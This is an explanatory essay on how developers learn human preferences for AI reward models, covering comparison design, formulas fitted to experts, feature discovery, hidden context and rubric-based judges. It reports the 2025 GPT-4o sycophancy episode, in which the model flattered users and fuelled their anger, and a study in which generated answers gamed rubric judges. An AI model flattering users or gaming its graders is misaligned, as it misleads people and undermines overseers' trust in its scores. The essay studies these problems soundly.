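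Comparisons can help here too. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a tool for improving the rules that a language model uses to score texts. It argues that a scoring rule needs to show what separates one score from another, so finding criteria in examples is not enough. If essays that earned 4 and essays that earned 2 are all well organised, organisation can't explain the difference, even if the marker often praises it.

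When criteria change halfway through, early and late grades no longer mean the same thing. A developer can reduce this problem by having annotators read a varied sample before they start and regrade some early items at the end.

### Should the choice or the reason come first?

For matters of taste, such as tone or humour, it is safer to ask the annotator to choose before she explains. Writing down her reasons then can't affect her original choice, and the developer still gets the explanation. If she wants to change her choice after explaining it, the developer should keep both choices, because the change may correct a mistake or may be the effect that Wilson and colleagues describe.

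An annotator who knows she will have to explain every choice may start to prepare her reasons before she chooses. Hoffmann and colleagues partly avoided this by asking for justifications in a random 8% of practice rounds. A developer could do the same, which would also cost less than asking every time.

For facts, code or calculations, it makes more sense to ask annotators for evidence before they choose. An annotator who has marked the wrong dose in one answer is less likely to prefer that answer for its pleasant style. When the comparison involves both facts and taste, she could mark any errors, choose, and then explain her choice.

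Developers can test whether the order matters on their own task by randomly assigning annotators to choose first or give reasons first. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the warmer of two answers when they choose first, and 45% when they give reasons first. This would show that the order changes their choices. To learn which order leads to better choices, developers could give each answer to some users and ask them a few weeks later whether it had helped.

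## How can a model learn preferences that people have not stated?

When people can't explain their choices accurately, a developer can look for patterns in the choices themselves. A statistical model can detect these patterns even if the people who made the choices couldn't describe them. Psychologists fitted formulas to experts' judgements in this way long before chatbots existed, and the formulas were often more accurate than the experts.

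### Formulas fitted to experts

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, studied 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. The psychologists rated 861 patients from least to most psychotic, using only each patient's 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that came closest to that person's ratings, without using the patients' real diagnoses to choose the weights. He then checked both the ratings and the weighted sums against the diagnoses.

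Of the 29 formulas, 25 were more accurate than the psychologist they imitated. The typical gain was small, with a correlation of 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the psychologists. The formulas did better 72% of the time even when Goldberg fitted them to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest.

An imitation can beat the original because people are inconsistent. A psychologist who is tired or distracted may rate a profile differently from the way she would on another day, while a formula always gives the same profile the same rating. The formula keeps her usual way of weighing the scores and drops the random variation. It also loses any real skill that a weighted sum can't express, such as recognising a telling combination of scores. Goldberg used an equation that separates the two effects:

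formula's accuracy = G × E

psychologist's accuracy = (G × E × S) + skill that the formula misses

E is how well the best possible formula predicts the diagnoses, G is how closely the psychologist's formula agrees with that best one, and S is how closely her ratings follow her own formula. For the typical psychologist, E was 0.46, G was 0.68 and S was 0.77. Her formula's accuracy was therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Her departures from it lowered her own accuracy to 0.24, and the skill that the formula did not capture raised it to only 0.28.

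Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, gives a reason not to credit the experts' weights with too much. He and a colleague compared the formulas with others whose weights they had picked at random, fixing only the direction of each (so that a better test score always counted in a student's favour). They also tried giving every item equal weight. The table shows the average correlation with the true outcome in five studies:

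| What people judged | People | Formulas fitted to people | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Lecturers' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

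Random weights did about as well as weights fitted to people's judgments, so most of the gain must have come from applying any sensible weights consistently. Dawes concluded that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features they had recorded did.

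Later research supports the main finding, though the gain is modest. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016), a meta-analysis of 35 studies, found that formulas fitted to people's judgments were more accurate than the people themselves in 42 of 52 tasks. On average, the formulas' correlation with the truth was 0.07 higher. The gain was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, and the gain for experts could be due to chance.

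Averaging many people's judgements also removes inconsistency. When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, the averages had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, higher than the typical formula. A formula fitted to these averages did slightly worse, at 0.33. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning that a formula fitted to judges' ratings will also copy any misconception the judges share about which information matters.

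A reward model is fitted to people's choices in much the same way, and it can smooth out their inconsistency while copying their shared biases. But Goldberg could check his formulas against diagnoses, and matters of taste usually have no comparable check. His formulas were also easy to read because each had 11 named weights. A reward model can have billions of parameters and outputs a single number, so a developer can't see which qualities raise the score.

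### Describing the patterns in words

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, present a method for describing what a set of choices favours, without deciding in advance what to look for. It works as follows:

1. **Subtract one answer from the other.** A language model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. (Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.) Subtracting answer B's embedding from answer A's leaves a list of numbers that represents how the two differ.
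2. **Find differences that recur.** The researchers train a sparse autoencoder on these lists. An autoencoder is a neural network that converts its input into a code and then tries to rebuild the input from that code. "Sparse" means that only a few entries in the code can be active at once. Here the code has 32 entries, called features, and about four are active for each pair. With so few available, each feature tends to stand for a difference that appears in many pairs. A positive value means that A has more of the quality, and a negative value means that B does.
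3. **Describe each feature.** GPT-5 reads five pairs with high values for a feature and describes what separates the answers, for example "uses emojis". To check the description, a smaller model uses it to say which answer has more of the quality in 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these judgements match its values better than chance would. On average, about 20 of the 32 features pass.
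4. **See which features predict the choices.** The researchers fit a logistic regression to people's choices.

The regression has this form, where σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(a + b × feature + c × difference in word count)

A large positive b means that people tend to choose the answer with more of the quality. The researchers include the word count because many qualities vary with length. If answers with lists are usually longer and people like long answers, lists could seem popular even if nobody cared about them. Including the word count lets the researchers compare answers as if they were equally long.

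Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. They tested how much the features explained by using them to predict people's choices. They measured the predictions by AUC, which is the chance that a model gives answer A a higher probability of winning in a random pair that A won than in a random pair that A lost. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

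Across the five datasets that the paper concentrates on, the features had an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same choices. On average, the features achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing, but the share was 93% for votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and only 30% for HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. The features leave much of what the reward model learned from HH-RLHF undescribed, possibly because they are based only on the answers and so can't show whether an answer suits its prompt.

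The researchers also compared the features with reasons that annotators had written for 5,000 choices. They had not used these reasons to find the features. GPT-5 judged that 60.4% of the reasons matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features.

The gap shows that the features capture differences people notice and mention. It is weaker evidence that those differences caused the choices. A feature is active because the two answers differ in that respect, whether or not the difference mattered to anyone. In the experiments that swapped people's choices, some participants sincerely praised whatever was on the screen, and reasons like that could also match an active feature. A third of the reasons matched inactive features, so either the judge was lenient or many of the reasons were vague.

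### Asking a language model to guess the rules

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) uses a more direct method, which starts with people's judgements of answers and looks for the principles that best reproduce them when a language model follows them. A short list of such principles is called a constitution. Developers normally write the constitution first and then collect the model's judgements.

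A language model takes a pair of answers and the person's choice between them, and generates rules that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". A program groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining rule to every pair and records which answer the rule favours, or that the rule isn't relevant. The final list contains the rules with the highest number of correct predictions minus incorrect ones.

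To test a list, or constitution, the researchers give it to a language model and measure how many new choices the model predicts correctly. This test reveals little when people want what the model already favours. On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary human preferences, GPT-4o predicted choices about as well without a constitution as with one. The researchers then reversed all the choices and derived new constitutions from 65 of the reversed pairs. GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed choices in new pairs with these constitutions and 27% without them. The method can therefore recover preferences that the language model doesn't share, at least when they are the exact opposite of its own.

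Movva and colleagues compared the two methods by taking the ten strongest preferences that each method found in each of five datasets. Of the 50 preferences from their own method, 43 improved predictions of people's choices by a statistically significant margin, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. The rules from Inverse Constitutional AI were usually broader, such as answering the question directly and with specifics. For the LMArena dataset, they included neither the preference for formatting nor the preference against refusals.

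These results come from the developers of one of the methods, and Inverse Constitutional AI did at least as well on one of the five datasets. When the researchers put both sets of preferences into the same regression, 34 from their method and 21 from the other remained significant, so a developer could reasonably use both.

*From Weights to Words* (2026) starts with people's stated reasons instead. Language models condense the reasons into a few named dimensions, which researchers can use to model people's choices. This should produce dimensions that people recognise, but it could easily miss an influence that nobody mentions, such as length.

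### What the choices can't show

We can't learn a preference from people's choices if the answers they compare never differ in that respect. Suppose every answer in a dataset about marriage takes a secular view. People's choices won't show whether they would have preferred a traditional view, however many pairs they judge. In the regression, the feature for traditional values would be zero for every pair, so any value of b would fit the choices equally well.

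The way a developer produces the answers therefore limits what anyone can learn from the choices. Annotators for two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, had the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models, and Movva and colleagues found that the answers differed mainly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers to each prompt, with instructions to make their values diverse. Those answers differed more in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options. A developer can find and describe the features that differ between answers without human choices, and so can check whether the answers differ in the right ways before paying annotators.

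A feature can also predict choices without causing them. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win, after accounting for length. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability usually had little to do with the prompt, so the annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant material. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, because 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

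The distinction matters because a reward model could learn the wrong lesson from the same choices. A model that learns that people dislike irrelevant advice will work well on new prompts, but one that learns that they dislike sustainability may give a low score to a good answer about insulating a house.

Findeis and colleagues point out that different constitutions may explain the same choices equally well. If all the polite answers in a dataset are also cautious, the developer needs some answers that are polite but reckless, or rude but cautious, to learn which quality people prefer.

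Rewriting answers is one way to get such examples. *RewardExplainer* (2026) presents a system that learns to explain reward models from counterfactual feedback, which shows how a preference changes when an answer changes. It finds, for example, that a reward model favours friendly, validating language. To correct a bias like this, the researchers rewrite the rejected answers to have the favoured quality too, so that it no longer distinguishes the preferred answers. Tests on a reward model show only what affects its scores, so a developer who wants to learn what affects people's preferences has to show people the rewritten answers.

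### Preferences that people might disown

People may choose according to preferences they wouldn't defend if someone pointed them out. On LMArena, answers with headings, lists and bold type were 19 percentage points more likely to win, after accounting for length. Some of this preference is reasonable, since headings make a long answer easier to use. But few people would say that a less accurate answer should win because it has more bold type.

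The strongest preference that Movva and colleagues found on LMArena was against refusals, which were 31 percentage points less likely to win. In the pairs with the clearest refusals, one answer correctly refused a toxic request and the other often contained unsafe material. Voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer. Visitors to LMArena write their own prompts, so many of these voters were choosing the answer that did what they had asked, and they might well stand by their votes. The objection to training on such votes is that a compliant chatbot could harm other people, who don't get to vote.

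Movva and colleagues tested the effect of reversing these votes. They trained reward models on the LMArena data with and without swapping the winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest. Swapping them raised accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark described earlier, from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Performance on other kinds of question did not change significantly.

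The change also affected LMArena's chatbot ranking, which uses Elo, a chess rating system that awards points for wins. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points.

Identifying the pattern let the researchers reverse a specific group of votes and leave the rest alone. Reversing those votes replaced the voters' judgement with the researchers'. There are good reasons to do that for dangerous requests, but the resulting data no longer shows what LMArena's visitors prefer. The reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong.

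A similar problem affected ChatGPT in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

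OpenAI had made several changes at once, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also noted that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

Before the release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the new model. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and usage suggested that people liked it. OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, but none of those it required before release measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the good results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

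The testers were right even though they hadn't identified the problem precisely. Some were more worried about the change in tone and style than about sycophancy, which wasn't on the list of things they had been told to check. Their unease was a preference they could only partly explain, so the fact that a judgement is hard to put into words is not a good reason to ignore it. These testers were unusual in that they had spent a lot of time with the model and knew OpenAI's written description of how it should behave.

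A single choice may also be a poor way to detect this kind of harm. If someone is angry with a friend, an answer that takes her side may be pleasant to read and win the comparison, but the damage would come later, if she acted on it. OpenAI has since said it will block a release because of testers' concerns even when measures of user preference look good. The new reward came from ratings of single answers, and neither those ratings nor comparisons revealed the problem, so the case isn't evidence against comparisons in particular.

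### Choices made for different reasons

OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that with 500 million weekly users, one default personality can't suit everyone. Neither can a reward model that gives each answer one score for everybody. Movva and colleagues found that jokes make an answer more likely to win on Reddit and less likely to win in HH-RLHF. HH-RLHF's annotators also preferred refusals to answers that helped with violent or illegal requests, while LMArena showed the opposite pattern. Developers often combine datasets like these.

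In 2023, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell gave a general account of what happens then in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They define hidden context as anything that affects people's choices but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, instructions or mood. In their example, a chatbot advises students on applying to university. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which badly harms the few who need the money.

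Researchers have proved that when hidden context affects choices, the Bradley–Terry method still ranks answers by the share of comparisons they win. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that people compare every pair equally often. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count, and it can produce strange results.

Suppose a user asks how to pick the lock on a neighbour's door. Answer A gives full instructions. Answer B declines and suggests calling the emergency services if the neighbour may be in danger. Answer C just says "No". Annotators judge which answer is more helpful in 60% of comparisons and which is safer in the other 40%, but the dataset doesn't record which criterion they used.

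| Comparison | More helpful (60% of judgements) | Safer (40% of judgements) | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A wins 60% |
| A or C | A | C | A wins 60% |
| B or C | B | B | B wins 100% |

On average, A wins 60% of its comparisons, B wins 70% and C wins 20%, so the reward model gives B the highest score. Without C in the data, A would have won 60% and B 40%, and A, the instructions for picking the lock, would have scored higher. The order of A and B therefore depends on whether someone happened to include C, a one-word refusal, and nobody chose this way of balancing helpfulness against safety.

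The rule can also reward dishonesty. If everyone judging helpfulness wanted A to win, they could pretend to prefer C to B. B's average would then fall to 40%, and A would have the highest score.

HH-RLHF contains this kind of mixture, because annotators chose the more helpful answer in one part of the data and the less harmful one in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on harmlessness preferred the harmful answer to the safe one 3.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% for the model trained only on helpfulness and 25.1% for the model trained on both. A developer couldn't simply use the harmlessness model, because it was useless for judging helpfulness.

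Their solution was to have the reward model estimate a range of possible scores for each answer. The range is wide if some annotators would give an answer a high score and others a very low one. A cautious developer can then judge each answer by the bottom of its range. With one version of the method, this reduced the preference for harmful answers to 13.4%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

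The ranges can also reveal context that nobody recorded. In another version of the method, differences between the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned from helpfulness choices alone, 77% when it learned from harmlessness choices alone, and 53% when it learned from both. A drop like this could alert a developer that annotators have been answering different questions, but it wouldn't show what those questions were.

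Recording the context when collecting the choices is simpler. If the developer knows which comparisons were about safety, it can train separate reward models and decide openly how much weight to give each. If it knows who made each choice, it can adapt to individual people. Community Alignment records who made each choice, and Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of its annotators prefer paragraphs to bulleted lists, although most strongly prefer lists. Learning this one preference from up to 16 of a person's conversations slightly improved predictions of that person's other choices, by up to 1.1% in AUC.

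Because each feature has a description, the developer can also choose which preferences to personalise. Movva and colleagues recommend starting with low-risk ones such as formatting. A chatbot that learned each user's political preferences might tell people only what they already believed.

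## When does it help to write the criteria down?

A developer can write down what makes an answer good instead of searching people's choices for patterns. This list of criteria, such as "mentions the main side effects" or "doesn't scold the user", is called a rubric. Unlike a record of choices, a rubric lets people see what counts, argue about it, and apply it to an answer nobody has judged yet.

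*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a prompt asks for a vivid description of a character in fewer than two paragraphs. One answer does this in a single paragraph, while the other runs to several and partway through drifts into something like an exam question. Two AI judges preferred the second answer because it was more detailed or vivid. A third judge, which had a rubric that included the length limit, chose the first.

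### How criteria go wrong

A rubric can leave out the thing that matters most. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks how much 120,000 in savings will grow to over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The rubric that people wrote rewarded an answer that asked for the missing rate. A language model's rubric checked only the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that assumed 3%.

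Criteria can also be too vague to catch a mistake. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a shop that accepts electronics returns within 30 days. An AI judge told to look for a "helpful, factual, and clear" answer may give a high score to a fluent reply that promises 60 days.

Even with good criteria, a judge still has to decide what to do when no answer meets all of them. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an answer had to name a real American football quarterback and take the form of a screenplay. One answer was a screenplay about an invented player, and the other named a real player but wasn't a screenplay. The AI judge counted how many criteria each answer met and chose the screenplay, although the people who wrote the rubric had meant both requirements to be compulsory.

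To measure how much the quality of a rubric matters, Zhang and colleagues collected 1,147 difficult pairs of answers. In many of them, the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. People wrote yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers. The table shows how often AI judges picked the answer that people had preferred:

| Judge | No rubric | Rubric the judge wrote | Rubric people wrote |
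|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The gap is probably smaller on ordinary pairs, since the researchers chose these pairs to mislead judges, and newer models may write better rubrics. But longer lists did not solve the problem. One method produced about 15 criteria per prompt and still missed more than half of the criteria people had written.

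A bad rubric can be worse than none. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) had a small model write several rubrics for each of 300 pairs and asked GPT-5 to grade the rubrics. A judge was right 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with a good one and 49.3% with a bad one. These figures somewhat exaggerate the effect, because GPT-5 graded the rubrics partly on how well they separated the preferred answer from the rejected one.

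### What a thousand people wrote

OpenAI collected criteria from the public for a dataset called *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). About 1,000 people from 19 countries judged answers to questions that depend on values, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Each person saw up to 20 prompts and ranked four answers to each. They then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own.

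People therefore wrote their criteria only after they had seen several answers. One criterion for the question about basic income is that an answer shouldn't hint that poorer people are lazy. Someone who hadn't read an answer that seemed to hint at this might never have thought of that criterion. However, four answers show only some of the possible faults.

The researchers used language models to remove unusable criteria, such as "I like this" or an instruction to be neutral while taking one side. About 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts remained, and the researchers released them in two versions:

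- **CoVal-full** keeps all of them, an average of 15.4 per prompt, including those that contradict each other. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion says to leave out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another says to include the Islamic context.
- **CoVal-core** keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that are supposed to be compatible. Language models merged and reworded the originals, and people reviewed the results. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

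An answer's core score is simply the share of the criteria it meets. For the full version, each criterion that the answer meets contributes:

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

The answer's score is this total divided by the highest possible total. Suppose 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 8. The fourth root of 16 is 2, so the criterion contributes 8 × 2, or 16 points. Participants never saw each other's additions, so a criterion that one person added has only that person's rating. If that rating is 10, the criterion contributes 10 points. If these are the only two criteria, an answer that meets just the first scores 16/26, or about 0.62. The fourth root gives widely rated criteria more weight, but one person's rating of 10 still counts as much as an average rating of 5 from 16 people.

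### Predicting a person and predicting a crowd

The people who wrote the criteria had already ranked the answers, so those rankings were a poor test of whether the criteria worked. Hitzig and colleagues therefore ran a second study with new answers to 140 of the prompts. It had 982 participants, 685 of whom had taken part before. Participants ranked three answers to each prompt: the crowd's original favourite, a version rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version rewritten to be generally clearer and more helpful.

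When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scored one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the order of the crowd's combined ranking more often, for 75% of pairs with the full version and 76% with the core version.

Hitzig and colleagues plot the first figure beside the rate at which two raters chose the same winner, because no score can match every rater when raters disagree. Suppose 65 out of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B. A score that puts A first perfectly matches the combined ranking, which doesn't show that 35 people disagree. The same score matches only 65 of the 100 individual preferences, the most that any score could match.

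A score can match raters' choices more often than the raters agree with each other, though. In this example, two people picked at random would agree only about 55% of the time (0.65² + 0.35²), while the score matches 65% of people. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) seems to overlook this. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI research reports, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper treats that as the practical limit for its rubric-writing model, whose rubrics picked the preferred report 65.68% of the time. But the three experts were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs, so always siding with the majority would match about 86% of their individual choices, which leaves more room for better rubrics than the paper suggests.

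CoVal's results also depend on which answers people compared. In the original study, the scores matched the crowd's order for only 61% of pairs with the full version and 58% with the core version, even though the same people had written the criteria. The four answers in that study took different points of view, while the three in the second study were versions of one popular answer. The criteria may be more useful for identifying an improved draft than for settling a conflict of values. Some of the agreement in the second study could also reflect general improvements in the rewrites.

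### Using criteria to argue about an answer

Hitzig and colleagues see CoVal mainly as a way to find out why one model does better than another. In one example, a parent asks for help talking to their child about the family's beliefs on being gay. GPT-5 met two of the four core criteria when it answered without extended reasoning, and all four when it reasoned first. The answer without extended reasoning lost points for not encouraging the parent to express unconditional love, and for not including both conversation starters and a script.

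Someone who thinks a chatbot shouldn't tell parents what to say about love can remove that criterion. The first answer then scores two out of three and the second scores three out of three, so the second still wins. Nobody could make this adjustment if the record showed only that people preferred the second answer.

The same example shows why people should check both the criteria and the scoring. One criterion is that the model should not express personal opinions. Another is that it should affirm that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones, which many parents would regard as an opinion. The first answer got credit for meeting the second criterion, although it only advises respect and leaves a blank for the family's beliefs.

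The second study shows that the criteria help to predict choices between new answers. This is an advantage over an ordinary rationale, which usually concerns one pair and so is harder to test. Hitzig and colleagues write that the criteria show why people preferred an answer, but that goes further than their evidence, because people can write sincere reasons that had nothing to do with their choice.

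### Criteria written by the developer

Developers also write criteria from the top down. OpenAI has its Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave, and Anthropic has a constitution for Claude. These documents apply to every conversation, so they have to be general, and people can interpret general principles differently.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) used the first study's rankings to check the Model Spec. OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, read the Spec and rank the same answers people had ranked. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

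The 80% figure doesn't show that the Spec itself matches what people want. OpenAI notes that the model had been trained on data related to human preferences, so it might have ranked many answers the same way without reading the Spec. Having the model rank them again without the Spec would show how much the document added.

OpenAI then tried two ways to turn the disagreements into changes:

- A reasoning model looked for patterns in people's rankings and explanations, proposed new wording, and tested whether it brought the rankings closer together.
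- A researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether people's written reasons supported them.

The researcher picked up on subtler points than the automated method did. In one conversation, only the researcher recognised that people would want the chatbot to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But one researcher can't read everything if many more people take part.

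OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, postponed others, and rejected some on principle or because they weren't practical. One reason not to adopt every proposal automatically is that someone judging a single persuasive political message may find it harmless, while the developer has to consider what would happen if people used the chatbot to produce millions.

### Getting criteria from pairs of answers

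Writing a rubric for every prompt by hand is expensive, but developers already have large collections of preferred and rejected answers. Liu and colleagues use these to produce rubrics automatically:

1. A language model reads a prompt, the answers and the record of which one won. It writes "hard rules", which the prompt states outright, and "principles", which are broader qualities that separate the better answer from the worse one.
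2. The same language model judges the pair again with the rubric in front of it. If it picks the wrong answer, the researchers discard the rubric for that pair.
3. The researchers train one model to write a rubric from the prompt alone, and another to choose between answers using that rubric.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which covers images as well as text, uses a similar check. It generates five candidate rubrics for each pair and revises or discards any that don't lead a judge to the recorded choice.

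An irrelevant rubric can often pass the check in step 2. If a judge would pick the right answer 75% of the time with no rubric, an irrelevant rubric that the judge ignored would also pass 75% of the time. Kawabata and Sugawara use a stricter test, which counts a rubric as helpful only if the judge picks the right answer and is more confident in it than without the rubric. They also train the judge to recognise and ignore misleading rubrics.

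Neither test shows that the rubric gives the real reason for the choice. If people chose an answer because it was longer, the criterion "covers the topic in depth" would pass both tests. For the scientific and medical prompts, Liu and colleagues used choices made by existing reward models rather than people, so those rubrics describe what the reward models scored higher.

In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to stop language models from inventing criteria to defend a first impression. To create training examples, one step lists the differences between two answers and marks each as material or immaterial. Differences in facts, reasoning or following instructions count as material, but differences in length and style don't unless the prompt asks for a particular style. The next step writes the rubric from the list of differences, without access to the answers or to which one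 people preferred.

This should reduce the influence of length, but it requires someone to decide in advance what should matter. The method might treat a gentler tone as irrelevant, even though it can be a good reason to prefer an answer.

### Do these rubrics beat ordinary reward models?

Liu and colleagues report an average score of 70.1 for their model across eight benchmarks, compared with 61.7 for the best rival of similar size. But those rivals were all judges that write out their reasoning before choosing. Chen and colleagues also tested ordinary reward models, which don't. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model judged correctly on two benchmarks, the second of which tests whether attractive style misleads a judge:

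| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, an ordinary reward model | 90.4 | 67.7 | 79.1 |
| OpenRubrics | 82.7 | 70.0 | 76.3 |
| Rubric-ARM | 78.3 | 66.2 | 72.2 |
| RightDiff | 86.1 | 76.1 | 81.1 |

Rubric-ARM comes from *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), which trains the model that writes the rubric and the model that applies it to predict the preferred answer. It did worse here than OpenRubrics, mainly because it scored low on safety questions.

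Only RightDiff beat ArmoRM on average, and the comparison left out Skywork-Reward-V2, a stronger ordinary reward model that scores 92.8 on RM-Bench in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The two papers may have run the benchmark differently, but there is no clear evidence that rubrics beat the best models trained without them.

Kawabata and Sugawara made a fairer comparison by training two kinds of judge on the same set of about 5,000 choices. Across four benchmarks, the judge that used rubrics averaged 78.5%, and the one that only reasoned before choosing averaged 74.7%. With a weaker starting model, the figures were 58.3% and 55.0%. Rubrics therefore seem to help a judge learn more from the same choices.

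Roy and colleagues looked for criteria that would apply to many prompts, and compared six ways of producing them. None was best on every test. Some criteria distinguished answers well but didn't predict which one people would prefer. For example, the answers in most pairs may differ in length, but people may prefer the shorter one only half the time. Keeping only the criteria that predicted the preferred answer raised judges' accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%.

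They also tested how easy the rubrics were to cheat. A language model wrote answers designed to score well on a criterion while defeating its purpose, and a second model confirmed which ones did. These answers fooled the judge 46.4% of the time. With safeguards, such as capping the score of answers with a particular fault, the figure fell to 36.0%. Judges can all be easy to fool even when they agree closely about a rubric.

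### Setting the criteria before training

Weng and colleagues write a separate set of criteria, called a prompt-level reward specification, for each prompt before the chatbot being trained has produced any answers. GPT-5 writes weighted criteria for the prompt, and another model writes small programs to check exact requirements such as a word limit. During training, a third model judges each answer against the criteria and also gives it an overall mark out of ten.

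Suppose the prompt asks for a thank-you note to a nurse, in under 100 words and without the word "hero". One criterion, with a weight of 3, is that the note mentions something specific the nurse did. Another, with a weight of 1, is that it sounds warm. An answer that fully meets the first and partly meets the second gets (3 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 4, or 0.875. If its overall mark is 7 out of 10, its second score is 0.7. If it keeps to the word limit but uses "hero", it passes one of the two program checks, so its third score is 0.5. With equal weights, the reward is the average of the three scores, about 0.69.

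On RewardBench 2, the rubric alone scored 77.0 and the overall mark alone scored 80.0. Together they scored 84.7, and adding the program checks raised this to 85.1. A rubric can miss how well an answer works as a whole, and an overall mark can miss a specific requirement.

Weng and colleagues also trained a small chatbot with each kind of reward and tested how well it followed instructions and how well it wrote:

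| Reward used in training | Following instructions | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Overall mark | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall mark | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall mark and program checks | 69.2 | 59.3 |

The ordinary reward model improved the chatbot's writing almost as much as the full combination. It slightly lowered the instruction-following score in the table, but on IFBench, a second test of instruction following, it raised the score from 13.4 to 17.9, compared with 21.3 for the full combination. Adding program checks to the rubric and overall mark helped mostly with following instructions, since a program can check exactly whether many instructions were followed.

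The method is cheap because it needs no human judgements, but its criteria for a good thank-you note come from GPT-5. A developer who wants to know what people value still has to ask them, or at least check the criteria against their choices.

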